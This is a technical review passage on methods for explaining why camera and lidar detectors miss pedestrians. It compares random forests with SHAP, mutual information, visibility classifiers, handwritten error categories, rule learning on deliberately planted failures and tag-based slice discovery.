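Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, fitted such a model to the small, fast SSD detector and to the slower Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. They used nuScenes, which contains 20-second drives through Boston and Singapore filmed by six cameras on one car. Their test set has 36,000 images with about 126,000 objects, all within 50 metres, of which roughly a quarter are pedestrians and more than half are cars. They counted an object as found if a box of the right class had a detection score of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.5.

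Each object has 22 attributes. Some describe the image, such as the hour, rain and the speed of the test car. Others describe the object: the size of its box, its distance, the direction it faces, how much of it is hidden, and how much the edge of the image cuts off. Several nearly duplicate each other. For example, the hour already shows whether it is night. To find the duplicates, the team trained a random forest for each attribute to predict it from the other 21. They dropped the attributes that were easy to predict, unless removing them made the main model more than 5% less accurate. This left 15 attributes.

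The main model is also a random forest. It was trained on about 90,000 objects to predict whether the detector had found each one, using only the 15 attributes. On the remaining 36,000 objects, it was correct 84.8% of the time for SSD, 81.4% for Faster R-CNN and 82.6% for RetinaNet.

Although these figures are similar, the forest improves on a constant answer by different amounts. RetinaNet found 69% of the objects, so always answering "found" would be right about 69% of the time, and the forest improves on that by about 14 percentage points. SSD found only 47%, so the best constant answer is "missed", which is right 53% of the time, and the forest improves on it by 32 points. The attributes are most informative about SSD, the worst detector, probably because it misses so many small objects that box size alone predicts much of the outcome.

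For RetinaNet, Ponn and colleagues give the full counts:

| | Forest predicts "missed" | Forest predicts "found" |
|---|---|---|
| Detector missed the object | 8,065 | 3,046 |
| Detector found the object | 3,195 | 21,658 |

If the whole forest were treated as a single rule for "missed", it would identify 72.6% of the missed pedestrians (recall), and 71.6% of the pedestrians it flagged would be actual misses (precision). It would also wrongly flag 12.9% of the pedestrians that the detector found (false-alarm rate). The detector misses 30.9% of pedestrians overall, so the rule's precision would be 2.3 times the base rate (lift).

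A readable set of rules will probably do worse. The team also tried a single decision tree on the RetinaNet data, which was right 77.3% of the time, 8 percentage points better than always answering "found". They tuned that tree for accuracy, so it may well be too large to read. A single rule can still be very precise about a small part of the data. For example, the three detectors found almost no one whose box covered fewer than 200 to 400 pixels, but engineers already know that a person 10 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall is hard to detect.

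The forest's accuracy may also overstate how predictable missed pedestrians are. The forest uses the object's class as an attribute, and RetinaNet's success rate differs by up to 78 points between classes. Part of the accuracy therefore comes from the detector finding most cars and no animals, which doesn't help predict which pedestrians it will miss. Ponn and colleagues don't report the forest's accuracy for pedestrians alone. They also split the forest's data by image, although they had kept whole drives together when training the detectors, so the same parked car could appear in both the forest's training and test data.

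Some misses will stay unpredictable however good the model is, because detection depends on the pixels, and two people with the same 15 attributes can wear different coats in front of different shop windows. Other misses result from how detections are scored. RetinaNet located about 5% of the objects correctly but gave them the wrong class, and if it draws one box around a group of pedestrians, most of them count as missed. More attributes would help with the misses that depend on appearance, but not with those caused by scoring.

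### What a ranking of attributes leaves out

A random forest cannot be read as a list of rules, so Ponn and colleagues explained theirs with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a single prediction among the attributes. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and measures how much the prediction changes when an attribute's value becomes known. Because the size of the change depends on which other values are already known, SHAP averages it over every order in which the values could become known.

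The invented detector that missed 100 of 1,000 people makes a convenient example. Suppose a model predicts the miss rate of each of the four groups exactly. Its average prediction is 10%, and its prediction for a small person in a dark image is 60%, which leaves 50 points to divide:

| Order | Effect of size | Effect of darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Size first, then darkness | 10% → 35% (25 points) | 35% → 60% (25 points) |
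| Darkness first, then size | 20% → 60% (40 points) | 10% → 20% (10 points) |
| Average | 32.5 points | 17.5 points |

In general, let M(S) be the prediction when only the attributes in the set S are known, and N the number of attributes. The contribution of attribute f is

contribution(f) = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! × (M(S and f) − M(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain f. With 15 attributes there are 32,768 possible sets of known attributes, too many to go through for every object, but a version of SHAP for tree models takes a shortcut through the structure of the trees.

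Ponn and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whom RetinaNet detected. The forest's output for this pedestrian was 0.60, slightly below its average of 0.63 but above 0.5, so it correctly predicted detection. Being close to the car and entirely inside the frame raised the output, while being a pedestrian and having a fairly small bounding box lowered it.

SHAP ranks features by averaging the absolute size of their contributions over many objects. In the invented example, size gets 9.7 points and brightness 5.4. Because the averages ignore the sign of each contribution, an engineer who sees only those two numbers can't tell whether darkness or brightness makes a miss more likely. The ranking also doesn't show that nearly half of the misses are among the 8% of people who are both small and in the dark. The rule "if small and dark, then missed" contains both the direction and the combination,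 and with real measurements it would also have thresholds, such as a height below 60 pixels. A ranking has none of this, but it covers the whole table, so it is a sensible way to choose columns for a rule learner.

A plot of the individual contributions shows some of the detail lost in the average. In the plot for RetinaNet, the largest contributions towards a miss came from objects almost entirely cut off by the edge of the image. Being a pedestrian sometimes raised the chance of detection and sometimes lowered it, so its effect must depend on other attributes, which the plot doesn't identify.

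The same study has a simpler measure, which needs no forest. Ponn and colleagues sorted the objects into groups by one attribute at a time, ignored groups of 100 or fewer, and subtracted the detector's recall in the worst group from its recall in the best. Some of the results for RetinaNet:

| Attribute | Difference in recall between best and worst group |
|---|---|
| Size of the box | 88 points |
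| Class | 78 points |
| Share hidden by other objects | 41 points |
| Share cut off by the edge of the image | 40 points |
| Distance | 37 points |
| Direction the object faces | 18 points |
| Day or night | 11 points |
| Rain | 1 point |

Box size ranks first here, but the detailed class and the share of the object that is hidden rank first in the SHAP ranking, which averages over 1,000 randomly chosen objects. One group of tiny objects is enough to give box size a huge difference, but most objects aren't tiny, so their contributions lower its SHAP average. The forest can also partly predict an object's size from its class and distance, and SHAP then divides the credit among all three.

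Individual findings are hard to interpret when correlated conditions share credit for a miss. For example, the detectors found adults about 10% more often than children, but children have smaller bounding boxes, so the gap may have little to do with age. Comparing adults and children with boxes of the same size would show whether age itself matters.

### When two analyses blame different attributes

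*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) compares three ways of producing such a ranking. It also uses nuScenes, but only its pedestrians, and studies six detectors that locate people in three-dimensional space. Three use cameras and three use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A pedestrian counts as found if a detector puts the centre of a "pedestrian" box within 2 metres of the person's position, seen from above. The camera detectors found 52% to 57% of the pedestrians and the lidar detectors 63% to 85%.

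Kendall's tau is a correlation coefficient based on how often, across pairs of people, the one with the higher value of an attribute is also the one the detector found. Like Pearson's coefficient in the drone study, it can be close to zero when a detector fails at both extremes of an attribute. Mutual information can still capture such a relationship because it measures how much an attribute reduces uncertainty about the outcome, whatever the shape of the relationship. The direction a person faces, for example, scored much higher on mutual information than on tau. Neither measure accounts for combinations of attributes, so Kuznietsov and colleagues also used a random forest, explained with SHAP.

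For the camera detectors, the three methods broadly agreed that distance, apparent size and occlusion predict misses. For the lidar detectors, tau and mutual information both identified movement as a predictor. The lidar detectors missed people who stood, sat or lay down more often than people who walked. A rule that describes a camera detector's misses may therefore be useless for a lidar detector on the same car.

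The methods can give very different results, as they did for PointPillars, one of the lidar detectors. By mutual information, the most important attributes were the person's posture and speed. These hardly mattered in the forest, which relied on the length of the person's box, the distance and the city district, and moderately on the wind direction and the dew point. An engineer using the mutual information results would collect more scans of people standing still, while one using the forest's results might look for a fault with long boxes.

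Kuznietsov and colleagues relate this to the Rashomon effect, in which several models can predict equally well while relying on different attributes. A person in mid-stride probably has a longer box than one who stands still, so a forest could use length in place of speed and lose little accuracy. A rule learner could also use either attribute, and whichever one appears in the rule will look like the explanation. The study doesn't report how accurate its forests are, so it is harder to judge how reliable the list for PointPillars is.

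The dew point looks like an unreliable predictor of misses. The weather data come from the nearest weather station and stay constant throughout each 20-second drive, and the analysis covers only 150 drives, so a value such as a dew point of 23.4°C can identify a single drive. If that drive happened to contain many awkwardly placed pedestrians, a forest could learn to predict misses from the dew point even though the weather had no effect.

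Conditions also varied too little to support conclusions about bad weather. The temperature never fell below 21.7°C, visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, and rain never exceeded 3.4 millimetres an hour. Rain was nearly irrelevant in both nuScenes studies, which shows only that these detectors cope with light rain.

Kuznietsov and colleagues also studied false boxes, which don't appear in tables with one row per person. They described each box by its distance, size and orientation, and found that the camera detectors drew more false boxes at long distances. All of these attributes are available while the car is driving, so the team suggests using a forest of this kind to monitor for false detections. As in the drone study, a monitor for misses can't use such attributes.

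### Hard to see, or missing from the training data?

A detector may miss people in fog because the fog hides them or because its training images contained no fog. Engineers can fix the second problem by collecting images with fog, but the first may require another sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, count a condition as a limiting factor only if performance falls as the condition gets worse, and if this fall doesn't simply follow how often each level of the condition occurs in the data. They examined 21 candidates with six networks, on more than 200,000 synthetic samples and on CityPersons, a set of about 3,500 real street photographs. For each candidate, they plotted the detectors' recall against the condition and compared the plot with a histogram of the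 condition's frequency.

Nine candidates passed, and occlusion had the strongest effect. The others were distance, height in the image, crowdedness, fog, wet roads and three measures of how sharp the edges are in the image, around the person and in the background. Crowdedness adds up how much a person's box overlaps with other people's boxes, giving more weight to boxes of similar size. If two people's boxes are the same size and overlap by 40%, each person scores 0.4.

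Brightness and contrast did not predict misses, but Bayzidi and colleagues advise against dismissing them until somebody has repeated the test with more balanced training data. The synthetic images include daylight and a low sun but no night scenes, so the result for brightness has little bearing on detection in the dark. The team also chose the nine conditions partly by eye. They kept the edges around the person, despite a low correlation coefficient, because the curve looked convincing, and someone else might have chosen differently. The results for synthetic and real images often agree, but the networks for the real photographs started from weights learned on the synthetic images, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the networks had been trained independently.

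In *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, Hagn and Grau (2022) train a classifier to predict, from visibility alone, whether a detector should be able to find an individual person. They then look for people whom a second detector misses even though the classifier labels them detectable.

| | Second detector found the person | Second detector missed the person |
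|---|---|---|
| Classifier: detectable | as expected | possible gap in the training data |
| Classifier: not detectable | better than expected | hard to see |

The classifier, a small neural network, receives ten numbers about each person: the position, width and height of the bounding box, the distance, the number of visible pixels, the share of the person that is hidden and three measures of contrast. It gets no information about posture, age or clothing. To obtain its training labels, Hagn and Grau rendered street scenes and ran a reference detector on them. They had trained this detector on similar rendered scenes. They labeled each of 17,012 pedestrian images "detectable" or "not detectable", depending on whether the detector had found the person.

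The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out data. How good this score is depends on how many people the reference detector found. If the detector found 87% of them, a classifier that labeled everyone detectable would also score 0.93.

In the second step, Hagn and Grau tested two detectors on new rendered scenes with about 150 different human characters. One detector was trained on real photographs from CityPersons, the other on real photographs from EuroCity Persons. Hagn and Grau counted how often each character was classed as detectable but still missed, and kept those for whom this happened in more than 10% of appearances. This left 23 characters for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the EuroCity Persons detector.

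Both lists include sitting and kneeling characters, especially children, as well as a man in traditional Arabian clothing and a woman who is waving. These are plausible gaps in photographs taken on European streets, where few people kneel on the pavement. Rankings and rules that cover only visibility factors could not have revealed these gaps.

To separate unfamiliar postures from other gaps in what the detector had learned, Hagn and Grau looked for near misses, in which the detector had drawn a box with an IoU between 0.25 and 0.5. They reason that in these cases the detector recognises the person but hasn't learned the pose well enough to place the box accurately. One near miss came from the annotation instead. The ground-truth box for a woman pulling a luggage trolley included the trolley, but the CityPersons detector drew a tight box around the woman alone, so the two boxes overlapped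 too little.

The method assumes that the ten numbers cover everything that makes a person hard to see, but they leave out some factors, such as motion blur and glare. It also assumes that the reference detector doesn't have the gaps the test is looking for. If the reference detector also had trouble detecting sitting children, the classifier could learn from the height and width of their boxes that such people are undetectable, and the test would not reveal the gap.

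A more serious difficulty is that the training data differ in more than posture. The reference detector was trained on rendered people, and the detectors under test were trained on photographs, so the detectors under test may miss a character because its skin or clothes look artificial. This can't explain everything, since most of the 150 characters are on neither list, but the software may have rendered some characters less convincingly than others.

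Classifier errors can also put people on the list. In the RetinaNet table above, the forest predicted "found" for 3,046 objects that the detector missed, which is 8.5% of all objects. If the visibility classifier made mistakes at that rate, an average character would come close to the 10% limit without any gap in the training data. A useful control would be to run the reference detector through the same filter on new scenes. Any character that also exceeded 10% there would be a poor candidate for a gap in CityPersons. The most direct check would be to count the sitting children in the photographs.

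For each of the ten numbers, Hagn and Grau also sorted people into bins and calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the bins with the order of their miss rates. It was 0.995 for distance, 0.993 for the share of the person hidden and −0.995 for the number of visible pixels. These values show that the miss rate rises or falls consistently across the bins, but they don't measure by how much. A miss rate that rose with every bin, but only from 10% to 11% overall, would give a correlation of exactly 1. The high correlations are therefore no reason to expect rules that predict misses almost perfectly.

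One of Hagn and Grau's measures of contrast with the background had a correlation of −0.953, but a measure with the same name failed Bayzidi and colleagues' test. Different definitions probably explain much of this discrepancy. Hagn and Grau compare the person's average colour with that of a narrow border around them. Bayzidi and colleagues compare how much the brightness varies within the person with how much it varies in the surroundings. A black coat in front of a white wall has very high contrast by the first definition and almost none by the second, because the coat and the wall are both uniform. Readers therefore need to know how contrast was calculated before they can use a rule that mentions "low contrast".

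Hagn's thesis, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (2024), looks for gaps in the training data without using a detector. It draws a boundary around the training data in a space defined by the visibility factors and looks for real pedestrians who fall outside it. This can reveal that a training set lacks, for example, distant people who are half hidden, but it would reveal a missing posture only if that posture changed one of the factors.

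### Error categories written by hand

The studies described so far use data to find which conditions lead to misses. Engineers can also write the conditions themselves, based on which misses would be dangerous. Feifel, Franke and colleagues did this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a 2022 workshop paper reposted online in 2025. They were dissatisfied with the standard test on CityPersons, which counts only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, so it can ignore somebody standing right in front of the car while counting dozens of people on distant pavements.

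Their rules use segmentation, a labelling of every pixel in the image by what it belongs to. They first pick out anyone whose own pixels fill less than 60% of their box. Such a person may be partly hidden, or may only be stretching out an arm, so a second set of rules checks what fills the rest of the box. This gives five categories of pedestrians:

| Category | Rule in words | People in the CityPersons validation set |
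|---|---|---|
| Foreground | clearly visible, at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background | clearly visible, less than 190 pixels tall | 1,269 |
| Hidden by surroundings | objects such as cars, signs or plants fill more than 70% of the box | 364 |
| Hidden by a crowd | other pedestrians hide the person | 438 |
| Ambiguous | surroundings and other pedestrians both hide the person | 130 |

False boxes fall into three more categories. A scale error is a box centred in about the right place but of the wrong size. A localisation error is a box that overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.25. Any other false box is a ghost detection, with no pedestrian near it. Feifel and colleagues worry most about ghost detections because these could make a car brake unnecessarily.

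These rules are short formulas, so readers can spot mistakes that would be very hard to notice inside a neural network. One rule mistakenly counts a person hidden by the surroundings as ambiguous if they exceed 75% of a threshold that they have already exceeded in full. Taken literally, this would make every such person ambiguous and leave the category "hidden by surroundings" empty, although the study counts 364 people in it. Readers can check the public code to see which rule the team applied.

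The threshold of 190 pixels is based on the distance a car needs to stop. For a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road, Feifel and colleagues add up 12 metres of braking, 4 metres that the car covers while its computer reacts, a safety margin of 2 metres, and 4 metres between the rear axle and the front of the car. The total is 22 metres, and at that distance a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels tall in these photographs.

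No learning algorithm would have found this threshold, because the threshold reflects the consequences of a miss rather than its probability. It also has weaknesses. At 50 km/h the same calculation gives 45 metres, or only about 93 pixels. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches 190 pixels at about 14 metres, so a child 18 metres away counts as background, although the car could no longer stop in time. A person who steps out from between two parked cars counts as "hidden by surroundings" at any distance, so the foreground score leaves out one of the most dangerous situations on the road. Rules based on measured distance would fix the problem with children, and the team expects depth data to improve the categories.

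Feifel and colleagues trained four network designs 11 times each and evaluated all 44 detectors by category, using the log-average miss rate. This is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine score cut-offs. In the usual version, the cut-offs are those at which the detector draws between 0.01 and 1 false boxes per image. In the last column of the table, only ghosts count as false boxes.

| Network design | Standard test | Background | Foreground | Foreground, counting only ghosts |
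|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

The standard test ranks the designs in the same order as the background category, so it mostly measures how well they find distant people. FPN-ResNet-50 is the worst design by that test. For people in the foreground it comes second, and in the last column its confidence interval of 1.2% to 2.5% overlaps with that of the best design. Someone who chose a detector by the standard score could reject one that is about as good as the best at finding people in the foreground, where detection matters most.

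The team also looked for the highest score cut-off at which each detector misses as few foreground people as possible. At that cut-off, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 foreground people, and the other seven missed one each. However, the detectors also produced ghosts, and the number varied widely even between training runs of the same design. The best detector still produced 0.48 ghosts per image, or about one every two images.

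A detector that found all 348 people could still miss up to about 0.9% of such people, by the usual statistical estimate. The team also used these photographs to choose the best version of each network and to set the cut-off, so the miss rate on a new street is probably higher.

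## Can rule learning recover a failure planted on purpose?

Nobody knows for certain why a detector misses particular pedestrians, so engineers can doubt a rule that attributes misses to the dew point but cannot prove it wrong. One way to test a rule learner is to give a detector a known weakness and see whether the learner finds it. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera Ruiz (2024) did this in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, using rendered vehicles instead of people. ("Neurosymbolic" methods combine neural networks with logic, and a slice is a group of images with shared attributes on which a model does badly.) The team later expanded the conference paper into a journal manuscript, whose 2025 revision has the fullest results.

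Collevati and colleagues generate images in which certain vehicles are rare, train the detector YOLOv5 on them and run it on new images. They turn each new image into a list of objects with their attributes, and learn logical rules that separate the images with errors from those without. Then they generate more images that match the rules, train the detector further and repeat the process. An error here means that the detector gave a vehicle the wrong class, not that it missed the vehicle.

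### Rare vehicles and their lookalikes

The images come from a modified version of the Super-CLEVR generator. Each scene contains three to six model vehicles, which come in 21 types and vary in colour, size, material and direction. Dirt bikes, utility bikes, articulated buses, pickup trucks and private jets each made up only 0.05% of the vehicles in the 10,000 training images, or about 22 of each, compared with roughly 2,800 of every other type. Another 2,500 images, used for testing and for learning the rules, contain all types equally often.

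The team trained five detectors on the same images with different class labels. Two of them used only broad classes, such as "air vehicle" and "land vehicle", and had 100% recall for every class even though some types were rare. Failures appeared only when the labels put a rare type and a common lookalike into different classes. One detector, for example, had to label utility bikes "urban bicycle" and mountain bikes "sports bicycle", and its recall for urban bicycles was 80%. That class is half utility bikes and half tandems, so if the detector got all the tandems right, it misclassified 40% of the utility bikes.

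Something similar may be true of people. A person detector has to distinguish people from background, so a posture that is rare in the training data may cause few misses unless it also looks like something else, such as a bag or a bush.

### Rules about objects and relations

Inductive logic programming learns rules from facts about objects and the relations between them. Here are four invented people:

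| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | behind a van | missed |
| Ben | behind a lorry | missed |
| Carla | in front of a van | found |
| David | behind a bicycle, with a van across the street | found |

The program also receives background knowledge: vans, lorries and bicycles are vehicles, and vans and lorries are larger than people. It looks for rules that, together with this knowledge, imply every miss and none of the hits. If B is the background knowledge, h the set of rules, E⁺ the misses and E⁻ the hits, then B and h together must imply everything in E⁺ and nothing in E⁻. One solution is

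missed(P) ← behind(P, V), vehicle(V), larger(V, P)

Under this rule, the detector misses a person P who is behind a vehicle V that is larger than P. V must be the same object in both conditions. David is behind a bicycle and near a larger van, but no single vehicle meets both conditions, so the rule does not cover David. In a table with the columns "behind a vehicle" and "large vehicle in the image", David and Anna would have identical entries, so no rule using only those columns could separate them. An engineer would have to think of the column "behind a larger vehicle" and add it by hand.

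Rules rarely fit real data perfectly, so the three programs in the study tolerate exceptions. Popper looks for the shortest combined description of the rules and their exceptions. FOLD-R++ limits false alarms, here to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 per correct alarm, which means a precision of at least 80%, 67% or 57%. FastLAS minimises a total penalty, with 4 points for each failure the rules leave out, 2 for each success they wrongly include, and 10, 20 or 30 for each rule. A rule can lower the total penalty only if more than a third of the images it covers are failures, because 4p must exceed 2(1 − p), where p is the share of failures.

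However, the study includes no relations such as "behind". Every planted weakness concerns one type of vehicle, which an ordinary table can describe. FOLD-R++ received such a table, with a set of columns for each vehicle in the image. The experiments therefore don't test the main advantage of inductive logic programming. Collevati and colleagues plan to add relations but expect this to take more computation. An image with six vehicles has 30 ordered pairs to check for each relation. Even without relations, FastLAS exceeded its one-hour limit on three of nine classes when it had to use all the data.

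### How often the programs found the planted type

Across the three detectors with planted failures, nine classes had a recall of 95% or less. The team ran each program on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, and tried three settings of FOLD-R++ and FastLAS each time.

| Program | Classes solved at least once | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| FOLD-R++ | 9 of 9 | 72 of 81 |
| FastLAS | 9 of 9 | 41 of 81 |
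| Popper | 6 of 9 | 14 of 27 |

The programs produced 445 rules, of which 418 (94%) mention the planted vehicle type. Many of the rules come from overlapping data, so they are not independent, but with 21 vehicle types to choose from, chance can't explain the result.

Collevati and colleagues define a successful run generously. They collected the attributes that appeared most often in the rules of all three programs and combined them into one or two candidate rules per class. A run counts as successful if at least one of its rules agrees with a candidate, even if that rule has further conditions, such as "large, rubber utility bike facing south". The runs are therefore compared with a consensus of the programs, though that consensus included the planted vehicle type in all nine classes. The manuscript doesn't report the precision or recall of the rules on new images.

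The candidate rules also contain conditions that nobody planted. They describe dirt bikes and articulated buses facing north, utility bikes facing north or south, pickup trucks made of rubber, and large metal private jets. The programs' settings are probably one reason. If the detector misclassifies 40% of utility bikes, the rule "utility bike" has a precision of about 40%, which is too low for FOLD-R++ at any of its settings. The program then has to add a condition, even though the vehicle type was the only planted cause.

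Some directions may also be harder than others, since two-wheelers look more alike from the front than from the side. Or the training data may include few or no utility bikes facing some directions. With about 22 utility bikes and eight directions, there are fewer than three bikes per direction on average, and the chance that a particular direction has none is about 5%. Counting the training vehicles by direction would help decide between these explanations.

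"North or south" leaves out many of the failures. Only a quarter of the utility bikes face north or south, so even if the detector had misclassified all of those, more than a third of the misclassified utility bikes would be facing another way.

### What the repair confirms

For each planted type, the team generated 500 images that matched the candidate rules, added them to the original training data and trained the detectors for another 20 or 40 rounds.

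| Class | Planted type | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban bicycle | utility bike | 80% | 94% |
| Sports motorcycle | dirt bike | 86% | 96% |
| Specialized bus | articulated bus | 91% | 96% |
| Offroad car | pickup truck | 92% | 98% |
| Motorcycle | dirt bike | 94% | 99% |

The other four classes gained 2 to 4 percentage points. A second round, with 500 more utility bikes facing north, raised recall for urban bicycles to 98%.

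An earlier version of the manuscript used 12 new images for each weakness. A reviewer objected that so few could hardly matter next to 10,000 training images, and the team switched to 500. But the 12 images had worked almost as well. With them, recall for motorcycles rose to 98%, and recall for high-speed vehicles, the class with the private jets, rose from 92% to 98%, compared with 96% in the later version. The training procedures differed, because in the earlier version training continued on the new images alone.

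The repair is good evidence that the rules named the right vehicle type, but it doesn't confirm that they named the right direction. The motorcycle class contains four types in equal numbers. If all its errors were dirt bikes, the detector misclassified about 24% of them before the repair and 4% afterwards. Only one dirt bike in eight faces north, so at least 7 points of this 20-point drop must come from dirt bikes facing other ways, although all the dirt bikes added for the repair faced north. Adding dirt bikes facing random directions might have worked just as well.

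Reviewers asked for a comparison with simpler ways of choosing new images, but the team compared the methods only in writing, not by experiment. More training alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the weaknesses persisted when the team extended the original training to 320 rounds. The size of the gains is less certain, because the team used the same 2,500 images to learn the rules, choose how long to retrain and measure the result.

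### From rendered vehicles to photographs

The 2025 revision adds an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which the task is to give each photograph one label instead of detecting objects in it. Collevati and colleagues sorted 11 types of vehicle into five classes. They made four types rare in the training set, with 27 photographs each of tandem bicycles, mopeds and station wagons and 53 of jeeps, compared with 500 of every other type. The language model GPT-4.1 described the vehicle and its surroundings in each photograph, and the researchers corrected the descriptions by hand.

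FastLAS now did best, succeeding in 34 of 36 runs. FOLD-R++ succeeded in 24 of 36 and never identified the jeeps, while Popper succeeded in 3 of 12 and identified only the tandem bicycles. The planted type appeared in 61% to 80% of the rules for each class, compared with 84% to 99% for the rendered vehicles. The task was easier in one respect, because the programs compared failures and successes within a single class, and each class had only two or three types. A program that named a type at random would therefore often have been right.

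Bringing each rare type up to 500 photographs raised overall accuracy from 80.3% to 90.6%. Accuracy rose most for leisure vehicles, the class with the tandem bicycles, from 62.3% to 90%. But accuracy for vans, which had no planted failure, fell from 88% to 85.8%.

This gave the team a naturally occurring failure to explain. Popper and FOLD-R++ found no relevant rule, while 40 of the 64 rules from FastLAS mentioned minivans, one of the two vehicle types in the van class. After the team added 500 photographs of minivans, accuracy for vans fell to 85.5%, a difference of one photograph. The team concluded that more balanced data alone would probably not solve the problem. However, they had also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to a hundred-thousandth of its original value. The network could barely change, so the failed repair is little evidence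 of whether the rules about minivans were right.

### Weak causes and missing words

Planted failures are easier to find than many natural ones, because each has one main cause and the programs have a condition that describes it. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people overall, and darkness, side views and crowds each raise the miss rate to 20%. With the settings in this study, a rule with just one of these conditions would be too imprecise for FOLD-R++ and would add more penalty than it removes in FastLAS. The programs would return either no rules or combinations of conditions that meet the limits, some only by chance. Engineers could raise the FastLAS penalty for an overlooked failure from 4 points to 10, so that a rule would need only one in six of the people it covers to be missed, but more rules that fit by chance would pass too.

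After the second round of repair, the failure was weaker and some programs had more trouble finding it. With recall for urban bicycles at 94%, the detector misclassified at most about 12% of utility bikes. FOLD-R++ still succeeded in all nine runs, but Popper succeeded in one of three and FastLAS in one of nine.

The study also doesn't show what happens when the vocabulary has no term for the cause of the failure. A simple test would be to delete the vehicle type from the data and run the programs again. Ideally they would find no rules, and if they returned rules about colour or material, engineers would have reason to distrust similar rules about natural failures. Running the programs on randomly shuffled outcomes would show how often they produce a rule when there is no pattern to find.

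Even a method's rank on planted failures may not carry over to natural ones, as Attaoui and colleagues' results for heat maps suggest.

A planted failure could also test relational rules about people. Engineers could remove every photograph of a person beside a larger vehicle from a detector's training data and check whether the detector then misses such people more often. If it does, they could compare inductive logic programming with a learner given only a table of attributes. "Beside" suits this test better than "behind" because a person behind a van is hard to see regardless of the training data.

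## Failure conditions named by vision-language models

In the planted-failure experiments, the attributes given to the learners included the cause of each failure. Engineers investigating a real detector can't count on that, so researchers have tried using large pretrained models that connect images and text. The earlier methods collected the failures first and then looked for words to describe them, but the descriptions were often wrong.

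### Describing failures after grouping them

One of these earlier methods, Domino, uses CLIP, a network that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers. A photograph and a caption that fits it get similar lists. Domino groups photographs that have similar lists and similar errors, and returns the groups where the tested model does worst. Someone then looks at each group and decides what its photographs have in common.

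In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that last step. They trained a network to recognise which everyday objects a photograph contains. They call this object detection, but the network draws no boxes. They then prepared 60 groups of photographs, with the same object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis, in every photograph in a group. Domino produced 20 of the groups, and PlaneSpot, which uses the tested network's internal activity instead of CLIP, produced another 20. The last 20 were random selections of the network's failures, for comparison.

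Fifteen students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs. For each group, they wrote a hypothesis about when the network did worse, marked the photographs that fitted it and rated how hard the group was to describe. To check the 180 hypotheses, the researchers searched the test set with CLIP for photographs that fitted each description and confirmed up to 40 by hand. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a general sample of photographs of the same object. They found the required 15 photographs for 136 hypotheses.

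| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random failures | 35% |

Only Domino did significantly better than the random selections. The random selections still led to a correct hypothesis about one time in three, perhaps because some conditions, such as being small or half hidden, make an object hard for almost any network to recognise.

Descriptions that fitted nearly the whole group were no more reliable than the rest. Of the hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test set has 400 people with umbrellas and the detector misses 40 of them, or 10%, which is also its average miss rate. An algorithm that looks for similar failures returns 20 of these people, 16 of whom the detector missed. A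 natural description of the group is "people with umbrellas", which fits all 20. The detector missed 80% of this group, but as a rule the description covers all 400 people, so its precision is 10%.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same condition for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, each student gave a different condition.

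*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites this study and concludes that a group of failures can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it. Its tool, SemSlicer, starts from a stated condition and tries to find every example that meets it, including those the model handles correctly. *VISLIX* (2025) similarly lets engineers describe a condition in their own words, then computes an object detector's performance under it. Other methods choose the descriptions before looking for failures and use them to determine which objects belong to each group.

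### Searching through combinations of tags

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to choose the attributes. The model compares pairs of images and lists their differences. It also lists features likely to make the task difficult, such as occlusion. For each attribute, it drafts a set of tags, adds any missing ones it finds in a sample of images, and then uses this fixed set to tag the whole data set. Fixed sets improve on the first version of HiBug, which could split similar people into several groups because it had "young", "teens" and "12" as separate age tags.

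A combination of tags is a rule. For example, "partly hidden: yes" and "clothes: black" form the rule "if the person is partly hidden and wears black". Its coverage and precision can be measured like those of any other rule. The only difference from the earlier tables is that a model filled in the columns.

With 30 attributes of four tags each, there are nearly 260,000 possible combinations of three tags. To avoid checking them all, HiBug2 first counts the objects under each single tag and drops tags with fewer than 10. It joins the remaining tags in pairs, drops pairs with fewer than 10 objects, and joins pairs that share a tag into triples. This keeps every triple with at least 10 objects. For combinations of four tags, the search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination. Finally, HiBug2 deletes any rule under which the model does better than under a shorter version of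 the same rule.

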